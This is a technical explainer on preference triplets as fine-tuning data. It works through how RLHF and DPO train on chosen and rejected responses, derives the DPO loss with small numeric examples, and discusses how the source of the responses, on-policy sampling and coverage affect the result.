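# Preference triplets as training data: prompt, chosen response and rejected response

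## What a preference triplet is and how RLHF and DPO use it

A preference triplet is a record of one comparison between two texts. It holds a prompt, a response that some judge preferred, and another response to the same prompt that the judge liked less. Developers collect thousands of such records and use them to fine-tune language models, typically once a model can already follow instructions and the remaining work is to make its good answers more likely than its mediocre ones. One complete triplet looks like this:

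| Part | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $x$ | Why should I let bread dough rest before I shape it? |
| Chosen response | $y_w$ | Kneading tightens the gluten, so fresh dough springs back when you stretch it. After twenty minutes or so the gluten relaxes and the dough keeps the shape you give it. |
| Rejected response | $y_l$ | Resting is an important step in making bread. Many bakers rest their dough before they shape it, and you should do the same. |

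The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". The judge may be a person, a scoring model or another language model. Here the judge presumably chose the first answer because it gives a reason, but the record doesn't include the judge's explanation or the source of either response. A person might have written the chosen response and a small language model the rejected one, or both might be samples from the model that will train on them.

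The two main methods for training on preference triplets are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score higher. DPO trains the language model directly on the triplets. Both methods can use the same kind of triplets.

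### Probabilities and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*, a distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling from the policy produces new text, but the formula works just as well on text that already exists. Anyone who holds the model's weights can feed in the bread answer above and compute its probability, whoever wrote it.

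Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses. Each record has a prompt and one response, with no rejected response for comparison. Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of that model, called the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both RLHF and DPO use the reference model to limit how far the policy, the model being trained, drifts from it.

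The last ingredient is a link between preferences and numbers. Suppose every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a score for how good it is as an answer to $x$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

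If the chosen response has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same probability as 3 and 2 because the gap is still 1, so a reward has no natural zero.

Under this model, judges will sometimes disagree, as they do in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labellers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Two judges who independently follow the formula at a gap of 1 would agree less often, about 61% of the time ($0.731^2 + 0.269^2$). An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6, if we treat all pairs as equally hard. At either gap, a fair share of triplets in an honestly labelled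 dataset will have the weaker response marked as chosen.

### The data that RLHF needs at each stage

RLHF usually has three stages, and each one takes a different kind of record.

SFT comes first and uses demonstrations, which are prompts with a good answer attached. In the InstructGPT project, hired labellers wrote these answers.

The comparisons come next. Labellers look at several responses to one prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a *reward model* on the result. This is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Its loss on one triplet is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability:

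$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. When the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. When it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The reinforcement learning stage needs only bare prompts. The policy samples its own response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this stage a quantity to maximise, averaged over the prompts:

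$$J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]}_{\text{expected reward}} \;-\; \beta \, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)}_{\text{distance from the reference model}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution lies from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The $y \sim \pi_\theta$ under the expectation means that the current policy generates the responses during this stage, so no file contains them beforehand.

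InstructGPT is a historical example by now, but Ouyang and colleagues gave unusually clear counts for each stage:

| Stage | What a record contains | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a labeller's demonstration | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | A prompt and a ranking of 4 to 9 model responses | About 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt alone | About 31,000 |

These counts of prompts understate how much data the later stages used. Each ranking yields many pairs, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The reinforcement learning stage ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one fresh response, or about eight responses per prompt. In the training loop, the reward model scored these responses in place of the labellers.

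### DPO starts from the same triplets

DPO uses no reward model and samples no responses from the policy during training. It trains the policy directly on the triplets, with a loss that falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the reference model. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF "with literally the same data".

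Both RLHF and DPO can use triplets whose responses come from a source other than the model being trained. RLHF uses triplets to train the reward model, which can learn from any labeled pair of texts. People often assume that RLHF needs triplets from the model being trained, because that model generates its own responses during RLHF, while DPO reads them from a file. But the model generates those responses in the later reinforcement learning stage, which doesn't use triplets.

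*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on identical triplets. For each of five preference datasets, the study trained one copy of TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and another with PPO against a reward model trained on the same triplets. One dataset came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so its responses were written by people, not generated by TÜLU 2. PPO on this dataset still raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 56.8 before preference training to 57.3, while the DPO model scored 56.7.

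Across all five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO, gaining 2.9 points in coding and losing 2.5 in truthfulness. This is a modest improvement given that PPO also requires a reward model and a sampling loop. The comparison does not isolate the value of sampling, because the optimisation algorithm changed too. PPO used extra text generated by the policy, but no extra labels.

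InstructGPT is a milder example of the same thing. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, and most of the comparisons it learned from were of responses by earlier supervised models. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes training the reward model on another policy's responses as the most common practice in RLHF, and notes that such a reward model then has to score responses unlike those it learned from. The source of the responses therefore still matters in RLHF, but its effect comes through the reward model, where it is somewhat harder to see.

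The main difference between the methods is that RLHF samples new responses from the policy after the triplets have been used to train a reward model, while DPO on a fixed dataset has no sampling stage. If the policy tends to make an error that appears nowhere in the triplets, the error can show up in RLHF's samples, and the reward model may score it low. DPO on a fixed dataset can only affect that tendency indirectly.

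### Who wrote the responses, and when

Writers often confuse the two pairs of terms that describe these arrangements. *On-policy* and *off-policy* describe who or what produced the responses: on-policy responses are sampled from the model in training or a very recent copy of it, and off-policy responses come from any other source, such as another model, an old checkpoint or a person. *Offline* and *online* describe when the data is collected. Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand, while online training samples and labels new responses as it goes.

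| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Pairs from the starting checkpoint, labelled once (on-policy only when training starts) | A finished dataset of responses by other models or by people |
| Online | The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, or DPO on fresh pairs at every step | Reinforcement learning on samples from a copy of the policy that is many updates old |

The top left cell is the one that causes confusion, and it happens to be the textbook recipe for DPO. In the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains a policy that starts as a copy of that same reference model. The dataset is offline, because nobody will add to it. At the first training step it is also on-policy, because the policy and the author of the responses are the same model. After a few hundred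 updates they no longer are. (The same outline allows for reusing public datasets instead, which is what many people do in practice.)

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) marks the difference between offline and online methods with one subscript. Offline methods draw every batch of responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$, while online methods draw the batch in round $t$ from $\pi_t$, the policy fitted to all the feedback so far. Both anchor the update to $\pi_0$.

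Those two cases are the ends of a continuous scale. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, let $s$ be the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and offline training has $s = \infty$. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems, using the model's own responses at every setting. The offline run reached 53.7% on the Math500 benchmark, up from 47.4% for the untrained starting model, and a run that refreshed the generator every 100 updates reached 58.9%. Both runs started with responses from the same model, so how recent the responses were apparently mattered separately from which model wrote them.

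Responses can also be stale in reinforcement learning. Large training runs increasingly generate responses on one set of machines while another set updates the policy, so the policy has changed by the time a response arrives. The training is still online, but its data are, strictly speaking, off-policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes corrections that keep such training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

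Papers use these labels differently. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition, and that some researchers count RLHF as offline when its reward model stays fixed. Guo and colleagues class all offline DPO as off-policy, including DPO on samples from the starting checkpoint, because the policy changes with the first update. They are right about the later steps, but their strict usage hides a distinction that matters when choosing a dataset. The model's own samples match its policy at the start of training, which may not be true of responses from another source.

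### What a triplet leaves out

A triplet usually records less than the judge knows. Suppose a labeller rates four responses to one prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, giving A a 7, B and C a 4 each, and D a 2. Turning these ratings into triplets means writing out every pair with a winner: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, and C over D. The tie between B and C is left out because the format can't represent it. The triplets also omit the size of each gap, so they don't show that A beat D by five points and B beat D by only two.

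A ranking of $K$ responses without ties gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate each response from 1 to 7 and then rank the whole set, and encouraged them to declare ties where two responses seemed equally good. The reward model was trained on the resulting pairs, with ties left out. Each response can appear in as many as $K-1$ pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that the model processed each response only once. A DPO file made from long rankings contains the same repetition, so it seems prudent to watch for overfitting there too.

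Lanchantin and colleagues avoided the repetition in their instruction-following runs by keeping one pair per prompt, with the highest-reward response as chosen and the lowest-reward response as rejected. This discards all the responses ranked between them.

How much this lost information matters depends on the training method. If all the pairs from a prompt stay together, the order of the responses can be recovered from them, but the distances between responses cannot. Standard DPO doesn't use the distances anyway. As Lambert notes, it gives every pair equal weight, so a slight preference and a strong one enter the loss in the same form. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for full rankings, based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods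 that train on an ordered list of responses, such as Preference Ranking Optimization. Pairs remain the usual choice, but a developer who has ratings should still store them with the triplets, because they can't be reconstructed later.

A triplet also omits how good the responses were and what criterion the judge used. "Chosen" only means better than the alternative, so both responses may be poor. In the example above, B scored a middling 4 and still appears as a chosen response. The criterion matters because it can change which response wins. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful answer containing a false claim could win a comparison under the first instruction and lose the same comparison under the second. The two resulting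 triplets would contradict each other, and neither would include the instruction that accounts for the difference.

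## Why DPO can learn from responses another model wrote

DPO uses the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each triplet to predict which one the judge preferred. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This doesn't require the policy to have written the responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed, by rearranging the RLHF objective, that a policy trained this way also maximises that objective under certain assumptions.

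A small example makes each step easy to check. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and set $\beta$ to 1:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference model usually writes the worst response and seldom writes the best one.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation deals with one prompt at a time, so its formulas can leave out $x$. With the KL divergence written out, the RLHF objective is

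$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

A policy that copies the reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. A policy that always writes C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.303$, so it scores $-0.303$. The best policy lies between them.

To find it, move the reward inside the logarithm:

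$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is the reference probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. In the example it equals 0.600 for A, 0.815 for B and 0.739 for C. These numbers add up to 2.154, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum, which is called the *partition function* $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

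$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. In the example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, and it scores 0.768. C's probability has more than tripled but is still lower than B's, because the reference model made B three times as likely as C. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce the reference model's influence, and at 0.5, C's probability would reach 0.66.

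This formula is no use for computing the policy directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens alone. Reinforcement learning gets around this by approaching $\pi^*$ through sampling. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

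The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It measures how much the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. In the example, the implicit rewards are $-0.768$, 0.232 and 1.232. Adding $\log Z = 0.768$ to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The partition function is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z$, so it cancels:

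$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

For B against A this is $\sigma(0.232 + 0.768) = \sigma(1)$, the same value the original rewards give. The cancellation doesn't affect the preferences or the optimal policy, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that both stay the same when two reward functions differ only by a constant for each prompt. They also prove that exactly one of the reward functions that differ in this way has the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

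The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and brings back $x$ because a dataset has many prompts. Let $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ stand for this policy's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The DPO loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the judges' choices under these rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

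This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Lambert remarks that DPO is at its core learning a reward model, along with the policy that maximises that reward, and that people often misunderstand this. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every triplet has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

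### The loss averages over the dataset

DPO can learn from responses another model wrote because the expectation in its loss is over $\mathcal{D}$, the triplets in the dataset, whatever their source. In the RLHF objective, the expectation is instead over $y \sim \pi$, the policy's own samples.

The loss can do this because it is a maximum-likelihood fit to the labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the probability of a triplet as a product of two factors:

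$$p(y_w, y_l \mid x) = q(y_w, y_l \mid x) \cdot \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the collection process paired these two responses, and the second factor is the probability that the judge then preferred $y_w$. The source of the responses affects only $q$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $\log q$ contains none of the policy's parameters, so it doesn't affect the fit. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats DPO as a binary prediction problem, with the prompt and the two responses as the input and the judge's choice as the label.

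The gradient shows the same thing at the level of a single pair. Averaged over the labels that judges might give, the push on the gap between two implicit rewards is proportional to

$$\sigma(\text{true reward gap}) - \sigma(\text{implicit reward gap})$$

which is the true preference probability minus the predicted one. Judges prefer C to A with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. At the start of training the policy predicts 0.5, so the difference is 0.381 and the update widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 2, the difference is zero. If the gap overshoots to 3, the prediction is 0.953 and the update narrows it again. Adding more A-C pairs to the dataset makes the pull towards a gap of 2 stronger, but the target remains 2.

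### Two mixes of pairs with the same optimum

Suppose two developers each collect 1,000 comparisons for the example prompt, from two different sources. The first developer's source rarely writes C, and the second's rarely writes B. The table gives the average number of wins under the Bradley-Terry model.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A-B comparisons | 900, of which B wins 658 | None |
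| A-C comparisons | None | 900, of which C wins 793 |
| B-C comparisons | 100, of which C wins 73 | 100, of which C wins 73 |
| Shares of A, B and C among all responses | 45%, 50%, 5% | 45%, 5%, 50% |

In the first dataset, B's win rate against A is 0.731, which means a reward gap of 1. C's win rate against B gives another gap of 1, so C is 2 above A. In the second dataset, C's win rate against A gives a gap of 2 and its win rate against B gives a gap of 1, so B is 1 above A. Both datasets determine the same reward gaps, even though the second never compares A with B.

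The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the optimal policy must make B $0.3/0.6 \times e^1 = 1.359$ times as likely as A, and C $0.1/0.6 \times e^2 = 1.232$ times as likely as A. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, they must be 0.279 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.343 for C. DPO gives C this same probability with both datasets, even though C makes up 5% of the responses in one and 50% in the other.

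Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would behave very differently, because its optimum reproduces how often each response appears:

| Training method | Optimum on the first dataset (A, B, C) | Optimum on the second dataset (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 0.242, 0.685, 0.073 | 0.107, 0.027, 0.866 |
| DPO | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 |

SFT trains the model to copy the habits of the source that wrote the responses, along with the judges' preferences. DPO's optimum depends on the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$. For instance, if the reference model gave A, B and C equal probability, the same labels would lead to probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

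### Why policy gradients need the policy's own samples

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF usually relies on a policy gradient, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

For RLHF, $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Each update raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to $R$. The average of these updates is correct only if responses appear as often as the current policy would write them.

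Suppose the samples instead come from another model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If we leave out the KL penalty for simplicity and apply the formula to these samples unchanged, training would settle at probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The policy would write B four times as often as C, although C has twice the reward, because the other model wrote B eight times as often as C.

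The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the source $\mu$:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the policy still equals the reference model, the weights for A, B and C are 6, 0.375 and 1. These weights correct the average reward of the other model's responses from 1.0 to 0.5, which is the policy's true expected reward.

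The product becomes a serious problem with real responses. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token response 0.9 times the probability that the source gave it, the weight is $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, so the response has practically no influence on the update. With a ratio of 1.1 per token, the weight is about 190 million. Even a steady difference of 1% per token gives a weight of 0.13 or 7.3, depending on the direction. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with off-policy responses, notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the length of the response, which makes plain importance sampling impractical.

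A few heavily weighted responses can then dominate a batch. Huang and colleagues track this with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which estimates how many responses effectively contribute to an update. In a batch of 64 where one response has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.1. Developers often cap or discard extreme weights, but this biases the weighted estimate.

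PPO and related methods avoid the long product by weighting each token by its own ratio. Han and Hu point out that these weights adjust the choice of each token but leave the text before it distributed as the source wrote it. The update therefore follows a substitute objective, which is reliable while the two policies are close. This makes these methods much better suited to responses from a slightly older copy of the policy than to responses from an unrelated model.

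Importance weights also require the probability the source assigned to each token, recorded when it generated the response. Public datasets seldom include these probabilities, and they don't exist for responses written by people.

DPO's loss also contains a probability ratio, but its denominator is the reference model's probability, which the developer can always compute. The loss doesn't contain $\mu$, so the ratio isn't an importance weight. The loss also uses the ratio's logarithm, which is a sum of token log ratios rather than a product of token ratios. A response with a ratio of 0.9 at each of 200 tokens has a log ratio of $-21.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, its implicit reward is a manageable $-2.1$.

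### Where the DPO paper's own responses came from

The DPO recipe nominally samples its pairs from the reference model but allows for public datasets instead, and the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues used borrowed responses in two tasks out of three:

| Task | Source of the responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a film review with positive sentiment | The reference model, a fine-tuned GPT-2-large | A sentiment classifier |
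| Summarising Reddit posts | A different model with similar supervised training | People |
| Answering a user's message | A large language model of unknown identity | People |

For the film reviews, the team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, giving 150,000 triplets. For the other two tasks, they used existing human preference datasets. No supervised model was available for the third task, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses.

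DPO worked with the borrowed responses. On summarisation, GPT-4 judged the DPO model's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. On the users' messages, DPO was the only computationally efficient method tested that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. These results are good evidence that training on another model's responses can succeed. But no task compared borrowed responses with the reference model's own, so there is little evidence of how much the change of source hurt performance.

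### The assumptions behind the result

The result that the source doesn't matter is a mathematical one, and it rests on four assumptions.

The first is that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which requires more than a consistent ranking. Wills and colleagues express the condition through log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of preferring one response divided by the probability of preferring the other. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of B over A, C over B and A over C must add up to zero. In the example, they are 1, 1 and $-2$. If judges instead preferred C to A only 73.1% of the time, the log-odds of A over C would be $-1$ and the sum would be 1. The judges would still rank C above B and B above A, but no set of rewards could reproduce their preference probabilities.

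*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proved that this assumption is necessary. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO has the same optimum however the pairs are sampled, as long as each response has some chance of appearing. If preferences deviate from the model, the sampling affects the result even with unlimited data.

The second assumption is ample data. The two datasets above have the same optimum on average, but a finite set of labels is noisy, and the noise differs between the datasets. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is about 0.08 in the first dataset and 0.25 in the second, where the estimate has to go through C. The second developer would need about eleven times as many comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as the first. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*,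 Han, Luo and Xu (2026) liken each comparison to a wire between two responses. The error in a reward gap grows with the resistance between the responses, so an indirect route through few comparisons gives a poor estimate.

Third, the comparisons must link all the responses. No maximum-likelihood estimate exists when the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, which Rafailov and colleagues cite on this point. A dataset of A-B pairs alone would leave C's probability undetermined. The comparisons that link two groups also can't all favor the same side. If C won every comparison it took part in, the loss would keep falling as C's implicit reward rose, with no finite optimum.

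Real datasets don't come close to meeting the second and third assumptions for any single prompt. Many have only one pair per prompt and one label per pair. DPO presumably works anyway because a neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so a comparison for one prompt also informs predictions about similar responses to others. The proof doesn't cover this kind of generalisation.

The fourth assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. In the derivation, $\pi^*$ could be any distribution, but a language model has a limited number of parameters and can't set the probability of each response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, in general, among the implicit rewards the model can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting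 each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward, the distance is zero under any weighting, so DPO reaches the RLHF optimum whatever the mix of pairs. If it can't, the resulting policy depends partly on the mix.

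## What still depends on where the responses came from

The cancellation in the previous section works only for responses that appear in some pair. Any real source omits almost all possible responses, and which ones it omits depends on who or what wrote the ones it includes.

### A response that no pair contains

Take responses A, B and C again, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a $\beta$ of 1. If the source never writes C, the dataset contains only A-B pairs, and DPO fits them perfectly whenever B is 1.359 times as likely as A. This leaves C free to take any probability below 1:

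| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps its reference probability | 0.381 | 0.519 | 0.100 | 0.582 | 0.608 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.582 | 0.768 |
| C takes over | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 0.088 |

The loss is the same in every row, so no amount of A-B data can distinguish these policies. If C were a terrible response with a reward of $-10$, the loss would still be 0.582 in every row, but the objective in the last row would be $-10.7$.

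Where training starts and how the model's parameters work determine which of these policies it reaches. If each response had its own adjustable score (a logit), gradient descent from the reference model would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. C's probability would end at 0.104, slightly above its starting point, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. That outcome is safe, but the policy would miss most of what it could gain from C.

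If the developer had sampled the pairs from the reference model, 19% of them would have included C. The gap in this dataset exists only because the responses came from a source with a different distribution of responses.

### How much coverage DPO and RLHF need

The usual measure of such holes is a probability ratio. A source $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

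so that the policy never writes a response more than $C$ times as often as the source does. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this ratio to separate DPO from RLHF. They analyse the case where the reference model wrote the responses, and they compare two conditions:

- Global coverage requires one constant that works for every policy, however strange.
- Local coverage requires a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

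With all three responses available, the global constant in the example is 10, because a policy that always writes C does so ten times as often as the reference model. For real text, the condition is very hard to meet. Of the $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-1000}$ or less, and an unrestricted policy could write only that one. Local coverage excludes such policies, but its constant can still be very large, since a policy at a KL divergence of 5 might give 10% of its probability to a response that has a probability of around $e^{-50}$ under the reference model.

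Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee anything about the RLHF objective, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They bound how far each method falls short of the optimum by a coverage constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the data. DPO's bound uses the global constant, and RLHF's uses the local one, which is never larger.

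RLHF gets by with less because it samples from the policy and penalises the KL divergence on those samples. Suppose every score from the reward model lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Moving away from the reference model can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

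This keeps the policy inside the region where local coverage applies. In the dataset without C, suppose the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and the developer clips all scores to between $-2$ and 2. The reward model was trained on no comparisons involving C, so its score for C is a guess. Even if C gets the maximum score of 2, the optimal policy writes it only 34.3% of the time.

The bound on the scores is essential because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, a reward model that could give C a score of 20 would ruin RLHF as well. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. By contrast, DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio with no natural limit, and the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset.

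Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are both 0.01 too low. The errors cancel when the two are compared, so the predicted preferences are perfect. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, each of the two has only $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the third response. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

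A language model gives every response at least some probability, so the real divergence would be finite, though possibly very large. Gopalan and colleagues raise a better objection, that the counterexample shows a bad policy fitting the data but doesn't show that DPO would ever produce it. Training with separate logits, as above, would leave the unseen response close to its initial probability. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee, but what training does without it depends on the model.

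Coverage also affects how many pairs a developer needs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure coverage by comparing how much features of the responses vary under the target policy and under the source. They prove that any method restricted to a fixed set of pairs needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\varepsilon$. If another language model wrote the responses, $C$ is that model's coverage of the target, so the choice of model can lower or raise the number of comparisons needed.

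DPO on fresh samples needs fewer comparisons. Training on the first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so its next samples cover the target better and their labels are more informative. The total number of comparisons is roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 46,000 comparisons, against a million for the fixed dataset. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry judges and a simple class of policies that includes the target, so these figures illustrate the scaling and are not predictions for a real run.

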